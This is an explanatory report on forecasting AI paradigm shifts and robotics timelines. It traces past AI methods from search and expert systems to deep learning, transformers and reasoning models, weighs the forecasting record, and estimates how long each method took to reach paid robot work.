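# Forecasting a paradigm shift in artificial intelligence and its effect on robotics timelines

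## What counts as a paradigm shift in AI, and what counts as a capable robot?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds systems to do tasks that people do by thinking, such as translating a sentence or proving a theorem. Robotics builds machines that sense their surroundings and act on them. Roboticists have repeatedly adopted methods that AI researchers first showed to work on text, images or games, so a forecast about robots depends partly on whether AI's present methods will be enough to make robots useful and, if not, when better ones will arrive. Forecasts about both AI and robots rely on terms that people use loosely. "Paradigm shift" can mean anything from a new theory of learning to a product launch, and "capable robot" can mean a machine that dances on television or one that can empty a dishwasher in a stranger's house.

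### Paradigms in science and in AI

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) gave the word "paradigm" its present use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that he used it in two main ways. Broadly, a paradigm is everything a scientific community shares, including its theories, values, instruments and techniques. More narrowly, it is an exemplar, a past solution so impressive that researchers draw new problems from it and judge later work against it. Newton's *Principia* is one of Kuhn's examples.

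Most research is what Kuhn called normal science. Scientists use their paradigm to solve puzzles rather than test it, confident that the puzzles have solutions and that familiar methods will find them. When a result doesn't fit (an anomaly), they ignore it or explain it away if they can. But if serious anomalies accumulate, or one undermines something everyday work relies on, such as a common instrument, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm. The field enters a crisis, and rival approaches compete to replace the old one. A successor has to solve most of the puzzles that caused the crisis and keep much of the old paradigm's problem-solving power, though it may lose some explanations, which philosophers call Kuhn-loss. Kuhn held that no rule dictates which rival should win, or even that the field must switch. A forecaster can therefore see a crisis before it is resolved, but can't tell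 from it when the paradigm will be replaced or what will replace it.

Kuhn's examples came from the natural sciences. Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, applies his scheme to AI, drawing on AI pioneer Herbert Simon's description of the field as a "science of the artificial", which aims to build things rather than describe them as physics does. Engineering bottlenecks therefore play the role of Kuhn's anomalies, and a paradigm can be replaced without being refuted. Expert systems, the programs of the 1970s and 1980s, applied IF/THEN rules taken from human specialists. Extracting the rules could take years, and the programs became brittle as they grew. From the late 1980s, machine learning derived the rules from data, but people still had to translate raw data into terms the program could use, such as turning a medical scan into the entry "large spots on the liver".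 Deep learning removed much of that work by taking in images, sound and text directly. Dhar's fourth paradigm, which he calls General Intelligence, is the large pre-trained model, a single system that handles many tasks, unlike the single-task systems before it. The move to deep learning also brought a kind of Kuhn-loss, because nobody can read a deep network the way a doctor could read an expert system's rules.

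A neural network, the exemplar of deep learning, is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in successive layers. The network takes in data as numbers, each layer transforms the output of the one before, and the last layer produces an answer. During training, a procedure measures how wrong the answer is and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Dhar notes that in a network for images, early layers may learn to detect lines and colours, and later ones windows, doors and street signs. A language model is a neural network trained to predict what comes next in a text. To do this well over a large part of the internet, it has to learn a good deal about the world that the text describes. Language models are usually transformers, a design from 2017 that relates every item in the input to every other.

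### Evolution or shift

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop beyond human level, describes the current paradigm as a recipe. Developers pretrain a large transformer on human-made data, fine-tune it in several stages and freeze its weights. When the model is in use, they add further computation, document retrieval and software tools. Improvements to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) count as evolutions of this recipe if a large community is already pursuing them. Examples include longer memory and learning that continues after training. A paradigm shift would be more drastic, such as a completely new architecture or way of optimising, perhaps brain-like "spiking" neurons on special hardware or pretraining by trial and error. Genewein and colleagues think such shifts are likely to come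 when the evolution of the old recipe hits a ceiling, which is the engineering equivalent of Kuhn's crisis. They consider it "near impossible" to predict the changes a true shift would bring.

Some of that impossibility comes from the definition. If an idea with many researchers behind it counts as an evolution, only ideas that few people work on can be shifts, and those are bound to surprise. The boundary is also unclear. World models, which predict how a scene will change, including in response to actions, have obvious uses in robots. The study presents them both as a possible shift and as an ordinary direction of current research. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, avoids a sharp line by treating the need for a new paradigm as a matter of degree. It describes AI methods as a family tree, in which a successor might share a recent ancestor with today's language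 models or only a remote one.

The reasoning models of 2024 are a good test of the distinction. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. On an exam for the best American high-school mathematicians, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. OpenAI added that the constraints on scaling this approach (giving it more computation, data or parameters without changing the basic method) differed substantially from those on pretraining.

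DailyAI's *OpenAI debuts the "o1" series, pushing the boundaries of AI reasoning* (2024) reported that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, called o1 "the new paradigm". Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggested seeing the models as a specialised extension of a trick users had known since 2022, asking a model to think step by step. Genewein and colleagues also place extra thinking time inside the current paradigm. A forecaster who bet in August 2024 on a paradigm shift by the end of the year would have won under Murati's usage but not under theirs.

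A better test than the label is whether reasoning training lets a model reach solutions it could not have reached before, or only helps it reach them sooner. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models before and after reasoning training using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts therefore has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. The trained models did better when k was 1, but the originals caught up and overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics test, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved around 9% more of the problems than the trained version at k =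 128. Training had made good reasoning more likely without adding a new kind of reasoning.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a mechanism behind this limit and a way past it. The usual algorithm scores each attempt against the average of its group. When every attempt at a problem fails, every score is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problems it cannot yet solve. Cai and colleagues supplied a teacher model's worked solutions to a small number of problems at the edge of the model's ability, then resumed trial-and-error training. Success within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, whereas the usual training had lowered it by half a point. So the limit can be raised, at least in models of seven or eight billion parameters, though here that took help from another model.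 Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model widens the range of problems a model can solve.

On this evidence, o1 looks like an evolution rather than a paradigm shift. It kept the existing architecture and pretraining, and the new stage mostly drew out abilities the model had gained in pretraining. But an evolution can still bring large gains. Genewein and colleagues list a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups among recent AI achievements. Robots might also improve greatly without a paradigm shift, and a forecaster who watches only for shifts could miss that progress.

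### Why handling things is harder than moving about

AI methods change one part of a robot, its policy, which is the program or network that turns what the robot senses into its next movement, many times a second. If a policy makes the robot knock over a glass, it can't simply try again, as a language model can after a bad sentence, because the scene it must deal with has changed.

Walking is a fairly contained problem for a control policy. The designers know the robot's body in detail, the goal of staying upright while moving hardly varies, and a foot that lands two centimetres off usually does no harm. To navigate, a robot must work out where it is and plan a route to somewhere else, and it succeeds largely by avoiding contact. Manipulation (grasping, moving and using objects) requires contact. Objects differ in weight, stiffness and slipperiness, which are hard to judge from camera images,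 and the range of things people want done with them is open-ended.

Humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree performed backflips on national television in early 2026, but they lack generalisation, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. *Humanoid robots may reach 'ChatGPT moment' in about two to three years* (Global Times, 2026) covers a speech in which Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, described a robot that almost gets hold of an object but fails to correct the last small error. He called this the biggest bottleneck facing the field worldwide. In the same speech, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from 'ChatGPT moment'*, Wang admitted that the company's robots are less efficient than human workers and need retraining for every new task.

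### What a capable robot would have to do

Wang has also proposed a threshold for the "ChatGPT moment" of robotics, named after the chatbot that brought language models to the public in 2022. In the version Global Times gives, robots will reach it when they complete roughly 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings, guided only by voice or text. This is less exact than it sounds, because Wang did not list the tasks, and fetching a cup is much easier than changing a bed. The threshold also sets no limit on the time a task may take or the damage a failure may do. A robot that completed 80% of tasks in 80% of homes and none in the rest would succeed 64% of the time overall. Even in the homes where it worked, a family that asked for ten things a day would see two of them go wrong. Others in the industry have proposed different thresholds. Wang He, founder of the robot company Galbot, speaks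 of 70–80% of everyday tasks without specialised training, according to Infobae's *Qué es el momento ChatGPT para los robots* (2026).

Measuring such a rate would take trials in many homes. TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027* describes a Stanford University experiment in which a Unitree robot, running on OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, cleaned up a kitchen it had never seen. The result is striking, but it comes from only one kitchen.

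The bar is nearly the opposite on the forecasting site Metaculus. Its question *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer on their own?* concerns a single job with standardised parts, which a robot could do at one well-lit bench. The difficulty is precision, and the page lists millimetre-scale work with several components at once as a factor that would delay success. A robot could pass this test but be unable to do most household chores, or the reverse. "Commercially available" also rules out laboratory prototypes. Another Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot …*, is about a machine that can learn new jobs from video and costs less than $20,000.

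An employer would apply a simpler standard, that the robot does paid work without anyone standing by to rescue it. Industrial arms have literally met this standard for decades by welding car bodies, repeating one motion on identical parts. It is harder to meet when the work varies, because speed, running cost and breakdowns then all matter, and neither Wang's percentages nor the computer-building test would measure them. Unitree has not met this harder version. In October 2026 Wang said that his company and others were running pilot programmes in factories, but that generalisation and efficiency both had to improve before large-scale use (China Daily, *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs*, 2026). Varied, unsupervised paid work is the best of these standards for forecasting useful physical work, because people with money at stake judge the results. The choice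 of standard affects the forecast date. Wang estimated in October that his own threshold was a year or two away, while the Metaculus estimate for the computer-builder has stood at August 2030.

### Four waits

Four waits with different causes separate today's AI from a robot that meets the employer's standard. One is the wait for the method. It may be zero if the current paradigm turns out to be enough, and Wang's suggestion in October that OpenAI's next model, GPT-7, might solve the field's bottlenecks is in effect a bet that it will be. If a new method is necessary, its publication date is a poor marker of when it arrives. Astral Codex Ten counts five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, most of them spent scaling up, and Genewein and colleagues warn that people may recognise a shift only at a scale that is itself costly to reach. For practical purposes, the wait ends when the method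 has been shown to work on some demanding task.

It then takes time to adapt the method to robots. Engineers have to turn a method that works on text or images into a policy for controlling a robot, find training data that include movement, and make the result work with real cameras and motors. This stage ends with a convincing demonstration.

Reliability takes longer to achieve than a demonstration suggests, because the chance of failure grows with each step in a job. A robot that completes each step of a 20-step job 98% of the time, and cannot recover from mistakes, will finish the job about 67% of the time. To finish 99 times in 100, it must complete each step about 99.95% of the time, which means cutting failures from one in 50 steps to about one in 2,000.

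The remaining wait is for production, which requires factories, components, installation, maintenance and customers willing to pay. The method-to-robot lag is the time from when a new AI method is shown to work outside robotics to when robots do useful work with it. It includes the arrival and reliability waits, and as much of the production wait as the first working robots require.

The four can overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total. Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, according to Global Times, well before its software was ready for large-scale work. A software update could give existing robots a better policy, but many of them will need new hands if they lack a good enough sense of touch in the fingers.

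## How did earlier shifts in AI begin, and did anyone see them coming?

Of the four waits, engineers have the least basis for calculating the one for a new method, so forecasters tend to look to history instead. AI has changed its methods about five times since the 1950s, if the reasoning models of 2024 count as a change. Each time, the central idea came before the success, sometimes by decades, and few experts expected the success when it came.

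### Search, then rules

The first AI programs worked by searching. A draughts or chess program tried out moves, looked at the resulting positions and kept the promising ones. Some of the people who wrote such programs believed that great chess play contained the core of human intelligence, and they made bold forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI predictions to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes Herbert Simon's 1957 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which in fact took forty. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain was 20 years away, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between about 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he had moved his date for a machine cleverer than any person to around 1994, give or take a decade. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that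 the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Simon and Minsky seem to have assumed that programs which already played games and did some mathematics would improve until they could do the rest, without any change of method.

Later retellings have made this record look worse than it was. Simon's best-known line, from 1960, is that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep their greatest economic advantage in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings, including some manual work, which fits robotics today fairly well. A 1970 article in *Life* quoted Minsky as promising machines with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied having said it, and the article has other plain errors. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists,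 only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50.

By then the search programs had run into trouble. According to Dhar, they made little use of knowledge about the world, which tasks such as medical diagnosis depended on. Expert systems supplied that knowledge as rules. Researchers were writing rule-based programs by about 1970, but the first commercial success, R1, came only in the early 1980s. R1 configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Minsky and his fellow AI researcher Roger Schank criticized expert systems in a 1984 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser cites, arguing that the systems rested largely on 20-year-old programming techniques which cheaper computers had made practical. Several later shifts also began when cheaper computers made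 older techniques practical.

### Learning from examples

Machine learning is nearly as old as AI. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt published a simple neural network in 1958, and a 1959 draughts program improved with practice. But researchers lacked examples to train such programs on. Dhar dates the shift to machine learning to the late 1980s and the 1990s, when companies had filled databases with records and the internet was beginning to add more. This shift is the hardest of the five to date because no single result marks it.

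In the years just before, governments and companies were investing heavily in AI, drawn mainly by expert systems. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own. At a panel in 1984, near the height of the boom, some senior researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" for the collapse they feared if expectations kept rising. The disappointment did come, but they had warned about hype, not about a rival method. They are a good example of people who foresaw Kuhn's crisis but not the paradigm that followed it.

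### The break of 2012

Deep learning is the best-measured shift. Its main training method, backpropagation, calculates each weight's share of the error, working backwards from the last layer. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues popularised it in 1986, and it worked well on small problems. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun used it to build networks that read handwriting, and at one point his system read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States. The networks gave disappointing results on larger and more complicated images, and by 2008 many researchers had moved on to support vector machines, a mathematically tidier way of sorting data into classes.

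Neural networks lacked computing power and labelled data, and people who were not working on neural networks supplied both. In 2006 the chip company Nvidia released CUDA, software that let scientists run calculations on graphics processors. Investors were dismayed, and CUDA downloads fell for three years after 2009. In 2007 Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, began ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". Her group calculated that students would need more than 18 years to label the photographs, and cut this to two years by paying online workers around the world.

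From 2010 Li's group ran an annual contest on part of the collection. Each program sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, offering up to five labels per picture, and scored an error if none was right. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' report, gives the best error rate as 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a network from Hinton's group in Toronto, now known as AlexNet after its lead author Alex Krizhevsky, cut it to 16.4%. (The often-quoted 15.3% is for a version with extra training data.) The runner-up managed 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so the older methods had stopped improving. The organisers' analysis on the ImageNet website shows AlexNet ahead of the runner-up in nearly all categories, so its lead did not come from a few easy ones.

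AlexNet resembled LeCun's networks of the 1990s in most respects except size. It had 60 million adjustable parameters, compared with 60,000 in a network he described in 1998. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced AlexNet, said that faster chips and bigger datasets would be enough to improve its results. This was a good forecast. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error rate in the ImageNet classification contest fell to 6.7% by 2014, to below the roughly 5% of a trained human in 2015, and to 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the contest.

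Hardly anyone outside a small circle had expected this. In a later prologue to their paper, AlexNet's makers recall that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so, in the reviewers' view, taught nothing about how to design a vision system. Most specialists assumed that people would have to design such systems by hand. Li thought neural networks were outdated. Hinton did expect the shift, at least in outline. His group had trained a speech-recognition network on Nvidia's graphics cards in 2009, with results that surprised even him, and he told a conference of about a thousand researchers to buy the cards.

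The field moved quickly once the result was public. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, and only one team did in 2012. The vast majority of entries in 2013 used them. Recognition therefore took 26 years counting from the 1986 paper, but only about one year counting from a result that rivals could not ignore.

### Transformers, pretraining and reasoning

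Before 2017 most networks for language processed a sentence one word at a time, which made training slow because each step depended on the one before. The transformer removed this delay by processing all the words together, which suits graphics chips. It also handles context better. Dhar's example is the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was wet", in which "it" means the road. If "tired" replaces "wet", "it" means the chicken. Earlier methods had failed to make this distinction.

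The decisive results came only when OpenAI and others trained transformers on a great deal of text, first with GPT-3 in 2020 and then, for the public, with ChatGPT in 2022. Some of this was probably luck. Dhar reports a conjecture by the researcher Samuel Bowman that predicting the next word happened to be a task of the right difficulty.

The blog Planned Obsolescence collected good records of what people expected at this point. In January 2021 the best model solved about 7% of MATH, a test made of competition problems for strong high-school students. Its creators reported that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. That summer the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt paid for forecasts from superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. They predicted about 13% by June 2022 and thought anything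 above 20% extremely unlikely. Steinhardt's own guess was lower than theirs. The best model scored 50%. On a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, where GPT-3 had scored 44%, the superforecasters predicted 57% and the best model reached 68%.

GPT-3 was already a year old when they made these forecasts, so they erred by underestimating how far an existing paradigm would go, not by failing to foresee a new one. AI researchers surveyed in mid-2022 made the same mistake. They expected it to take years before a model could write a passable high-school history essay, but ChatGPT appeared a few months later. The median date researchers gave for machines that outperform people at every task then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys taken a year apart, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

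The reasoning models of 2024 also combined older techniques. The Google DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games in 2015 was based on a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 1992, and step-by-step prompting dated from 2022. Earlier models were probably too weak for the combination to work, since reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. OpenAI's o1 was the decisive result, and its successor o3 soon raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, from 2% to 24%.

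In 2023 Planned Obsolescence predicted that experts would be surprised again, and they were. It argued that spending on the largest training run would probably pass a billion dollars by 2025 and bring another leap. The leap came, but much of it was due to training models to reason, which the post had not mentioned. Forecasting was easier once the new method was known. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people whose median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%. The organisers added o3's results to the survey's background figures several weeks after it opened, so some respondents had already seen the jump. Even so, the group underestimated the combined annualised revenue of three leading AI companies, guessing $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

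### How large were the jumps?

The research group AI Impacts has tried to measure how often technology leaps ahead of its own trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, defines a discontinuity by how many years early a result arrives. If a measure stood at x₀, had been rising by r a year, and stands at x₁ after t years, then

years early = (x₁ − x₀) / r − t.

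In an example from AI Impacts, something that had been improving by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and jumps of more than 100 years large. It also judged by eye whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from a trend regular enough to extrapolate.

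The group examined 38 trends in 21 case studies and found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, spread across 20 of the trends. These came from 63 events, only ten of which produced a jump that was both large and robust. The ten include the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, which arrived about 2,000 years early in message speed, and nuclear weapons, which arrived about 7,000 years early in energy released per weight of explosive.

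AlexNet is not on the list. A separate AI Impacts page, *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, puts it only three to six years ahead of the earlier trend. The best error rate fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, then by 9.4 points in 2012. That was nearly four years of progress in one, so AlexNet was about three years early. The six-year figure uses the reciprocal of the error rate, to allow for each further point being harder to remove. Only two earlier contests define the trend, so neither figure deserves much weight. Still, a change of method that remade the whole field produced only a modest jump on the field's own benchmark. Chess ratings had no jump equal to even ten years of progress between 1984 and 2018.

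Most of the discontinuities were in the same kind of measure. Seventy-three of the 88 came from 16 trends in what AI Impacts calls product features, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, which are desirable but not the whole point of the product. Six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had only two discontinuities in total. This is weak evidence, because it rests on six trends, that a robot's working output may be less likely to jump than its top speed or its best backflip. Several jumps also marked a lasting change in the rate of progress. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and after the jump of 1987 it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Other jumps came when a new technology crossed a threshold. Ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919, when an aeroplane first had the range to fly it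 non-stop, so years of improvement in aircraft appeared in the record all at once.

These counts do not come from a random sample of technologies. According to its 2019 methodology, AI Impacts began with around ninety suggestions of changes that might have been discontinuous and chose trends likely to contain jumps. It describes its frequencies as a loose upper bound. About a third of its trends (12 of 38) had a large, robust jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate and more impressionistic review, judged that 12 of 50 technologies had a big jump.

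### What recurs, and what hindsight adds

| Method | Central idea | Decisive result | What held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Rules taken from specialists, late 1960s | R1 in commercial use, early 1980s | Costly computing |
| Statistical learning | Programs that learn from examples, late 1950s | No single result; late 1980s and 1990s | Too few digital records |
| Deep learning | Backpropagation popularised, 1986 | AlexNet, 2012 | Too little labelled data and computation |
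| Large pretrained models | The transformer, 2017 | GPT-3, 2020; ChatGPT, 2022 | Scale of training |
| Reasoning models | Reinforcement learning, by 1992; step-by-step prompting, 2022 | o1, 2024 | Probably, weak underlying models |

Earlier advances in AI often seem to have begun when cheaper computing or more data made old ideas practical. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* found that a set of well-known advances came, on average, about 18 years after the key algorithm was proposed but less than three years after the key dataset became available. The essay suggests that data may have been the bottleneck. That fits ImageNet very well, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers often build a dataset because a task has begun to seem feasible, so we would expect a short gap even if something else had been the obstacle. The list also includes only advances that happened,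 so it leaves out datasets that led nowhere.

The dates in the table have a similar weakness, because choosing them required hindsight. Deep learning's delay was 26 years if we count from backpropagation, and 54 if we count from Rosenblatt's network of 1958. Nobody in 1990 could have said which paper to count from.

Survivorship bias is the more serious problem. Neural networks were neglected before they succeeded, and the next paradigm may also be sitting in an unfashionable laboratory today, but their success is weak evidence for this because histories rarely cover the neglected ideas that failed. Cyc, a project to write human common sense into a computer by hand, also had determined backers, and Dhar records that it did not work as its designers had hoped. Genewein and colleagues list brain-like "spiking" networks as a possible future shift. These have not yet had a breakthrough like the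 one neural networks had in 2012, and the delay alone doesn't show whether they are early or wrong. A fair test would start from a list of the ideas that looked equally promising in, say, 1990 and follow every one of them.

The same goes for people. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, admits he thought several young acquaintances were making a bad bet when they staked their careers on AI, and they turned out to be right. Those who staked careers on expert systems in 1985 were presumably just as sincere. A reader of the Understanding AI article argued in a comment that the sceptics of 2008 had been correct, because neural networks, graphics chips and giant image collections worked only in combination, and nobody had yet combined them. This seems too generous to the sceptics, since most of them doubted that the combination was worth trying, but it does explain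 how well-informed people could be so wrong.

Hindsight can also make early critics look more prescient than they were. In a 1965 report, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the AI methods of the day would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser finds his reasons largely correct and thinks he would have been persuaded at the time, but concedes that he can never know how the report would have read to someone who didn't know what happened over the next fifty years. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, is a stronger example of foresight because he proposed an alternative. In 1961 he suggested that tasks such as recognising patterns might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had a describable job and groups of components did the work together, which is a fair description of a neural network. Two years later he said he expected nothing spectacular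 from imitating the brain's neurons for a decade or two, barring a breakthrough in neurophysiology, but he did not predict when the approach would succeed.

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that forecasters often stated long-range predictions too imprecisely to be judged. Those that can be judged have erred in both directions. Simon and Minsky expected too much of the methods they had, while the vision researchers of 2008 and the superforecasters of 2021 expected too little of neural networks, so always adding or subtracting a few years won't correct expert forecasts.

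The best early success in forecasting AI was limited to chess. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) judge most past attempts to forecast AI ineffective, but make an exception for Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In 1995 Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line and correctly predicted that a machine would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. They had an agreed measure, thirty years of data and a fixed target. Simon had none of this data when he forecast the same event in 1957, and his forecast was off by three decades.

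## How long did earlier AI methods take to reach robots?

Robotics has no equivalent of the chess ratings that Russell and Norvig extended, so anyone measuring how long a method took to reach robots has to use dates. In the table, "breakthrough elsewhere" means the decisive result outside robotics, and "first paid use" means an early, clear example of a customer relying on a robot that ran on the method.

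| Method and robot use | Breakthrough elsewhere | First convincing robot result | First paid use | Lag to paid use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, for grasping and warehouse picking | AlexNet, 2012 | Google's grasping arms, 2016 | A German warehouse, 2019 | About 7 years |
| Deep reinforcement learning, for legged walking | Atari games, 2015 | ANYmal, 2019 | Spot, by 2024 | About 9 years |
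| Large transformers, for robot models | GPT-3, 2020 | RT-2, 2023 | Narrow jobs, about 2025 | About 5 years |
| Machine learning, for driverless cars | No single result; 1990s | DARPA challenges, 2005 and 2007 | Waymo in Phoenix, 2020 | 20 to 30 years |

Most of these dates could reasonably shift by a year or two, and the lag for driving could shift by a decade. All four methods reached robots, so these cases don't show how often a method never does.

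### Picking things up

Choosing where to grip an object starts from a picture, so the method behind AlexNet's success with photographs had an obvious use in robotics. A group at Cornell University trained a deep network to choose grasps as early as 2013, but a larger experiment at Google in 2016 was more convincing. Over two months, between six and 14 robot arms made about 800,000 attempts to pick household objects out of bins. A network learned from these attempts to estimate the chance that a grasp would succeed, given the camera image and a proposed movement. The arm kept choosing the most promising movement as it approached an object. Alex Krizhevsky, by then at Google, co-wrote the paper.

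Google collected all this data on real arms because contact is hard to simulate. A simulator can only approximate an object's weight, stiffness and slipperiness, and a slightly wrong value can turn a firm hold into a slip. In 2017 researchers at Berkeley partly avoided the problem with Dex-Net 2.0, a system they trained on 6.7 million computer-generated depth images, each paired with a grasp that a simplified physical model had scored in advance. This approach works well for lifting a rigid object but helps much less with folding a shirt, where the robot has to manage contact from start to finish.

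In 2019, seven years after AlexNet, a robot running software from the start-up Covariant began picking electrical parts in a German wholesaler's warehouse. The lag was this short partly because warehouse picking leaves out most of what makes manipulation hard. A suction cup needs only one good patch of surface, and the job ends when the item drops into the next box. A missed pick wastes a few seconds. Fourteen years after AlexNet, no company has shown a robot that handles unfamiliar objects in general as dependably. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) attributes much of this gap to a shortage of data. Developers train language models on trillions of words and word fragments, but the largest robot datasets hold about a million recorded episodes.

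### Learning to walk in simulation

Reinforcement learning was hard to apply to robots for a different reason. DeepMind's Atari program could lose thousands of games while it learned, but a robot that falls over thousands of times will break. Researchers therefore had to train policies mostly in simulation, where a policy may come to depend on quirks of the simulator and then do worse on the physical robot. Roboticists call this drop in performance the sim-to-real gap.

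Walking suits simulation better than grasping does, because a walking robot touches the world at only a few points, mostly its feet. Engineers vary whatever they don't know exactly. Each simulated run uses new values for the friction of the ground, the robot's mass, the strength of its motors and the delay in its sensors, and may also include a shove. A policy that keeps the simulated robot upright across the whole range should also work on the real one, if the real values fall within that range.

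In 2018 a Google group used this technique, called domain randomisation, to make a small four-legged robot trot and gallop. The next year researchers at ETH Zurich published results for ANYmal, a larger four-legged machine. Its motors were hard to describe with formulas, so the researchers recorded real ones and trained a second network to imitate them inside the simulator. ANYmal then ran 25% faster than it ever had, and learned to get up after a fall. By 2021 a team from the same university and Nvidia was simulating thousands of robots at once on a single graphics card, and its policy learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes.

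Reinforcement learning reached customers later than these demonstrations might suggest. Boston Dynamics put Spot, its four-legged inspection robot, on general sale in 2020 with walking software that engineers had designed by hand. The company did not describe adding reinforcement learning to the version it ships until 2024. Part of the nine-year lag reflects how well the old software worked, since a new method has to beat the old one before anyone switches.

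### Transformers and robot models

Transformers took the least time. According to the website Understanding Robots, the first steps came in April 2022, before ChatGPT, when Google researchers released SayCan. It used a language model to break a request such as cleaning up a spill into smaller tasks, beginning with fetching a rag, but other software had to move the robot. In 2023 a Google team took a language model that could already interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The resulting model, RT-2, output gripper positions directly, which made it the first vision-language-action model.

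RT-2 was still too slow for much real work. Its largest version had 55 billion parameters, ran on four AI chips outside the robot and issued only one to three commands a second. π0, a later model from the start-up Physical Intelligence, has 3.3 billion parameters and needs 73 milliseconds to compute a full second of movement. Paid work in narrow jobs, such as folding laundry and handling parcels, seems to have begun in about 2025. This is the least certain date in the table because companies rarely disclose how often a person steps in.

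The lag was probably short because these robots used models already trained on internet data. Google's 2016 grasping network had to learn from the robot arms' own attempts, whereas RT-2 started with a model that had already learned what a rag is and how people use one. Google also had the language models, the robots and people who understood both, so it didn't have to wait for another company to release anything.

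### Driverless cars

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert in 2004. The best entrant got about seven miles along a course of more than 140. A year later five vehicles finished a similar course. The winner, from Stanford University, used lasers to identify drivable ground nearby. Its software used machine learning to learn, as the vehicle drove, what that ground looked like in camera images, so it could recognize similar ground further ahead. In 2007 six teams completed DARPA's Urban Challenge, which added traffic and junctions. Google started its own driverless-car project in 2009. That project became the company Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020.

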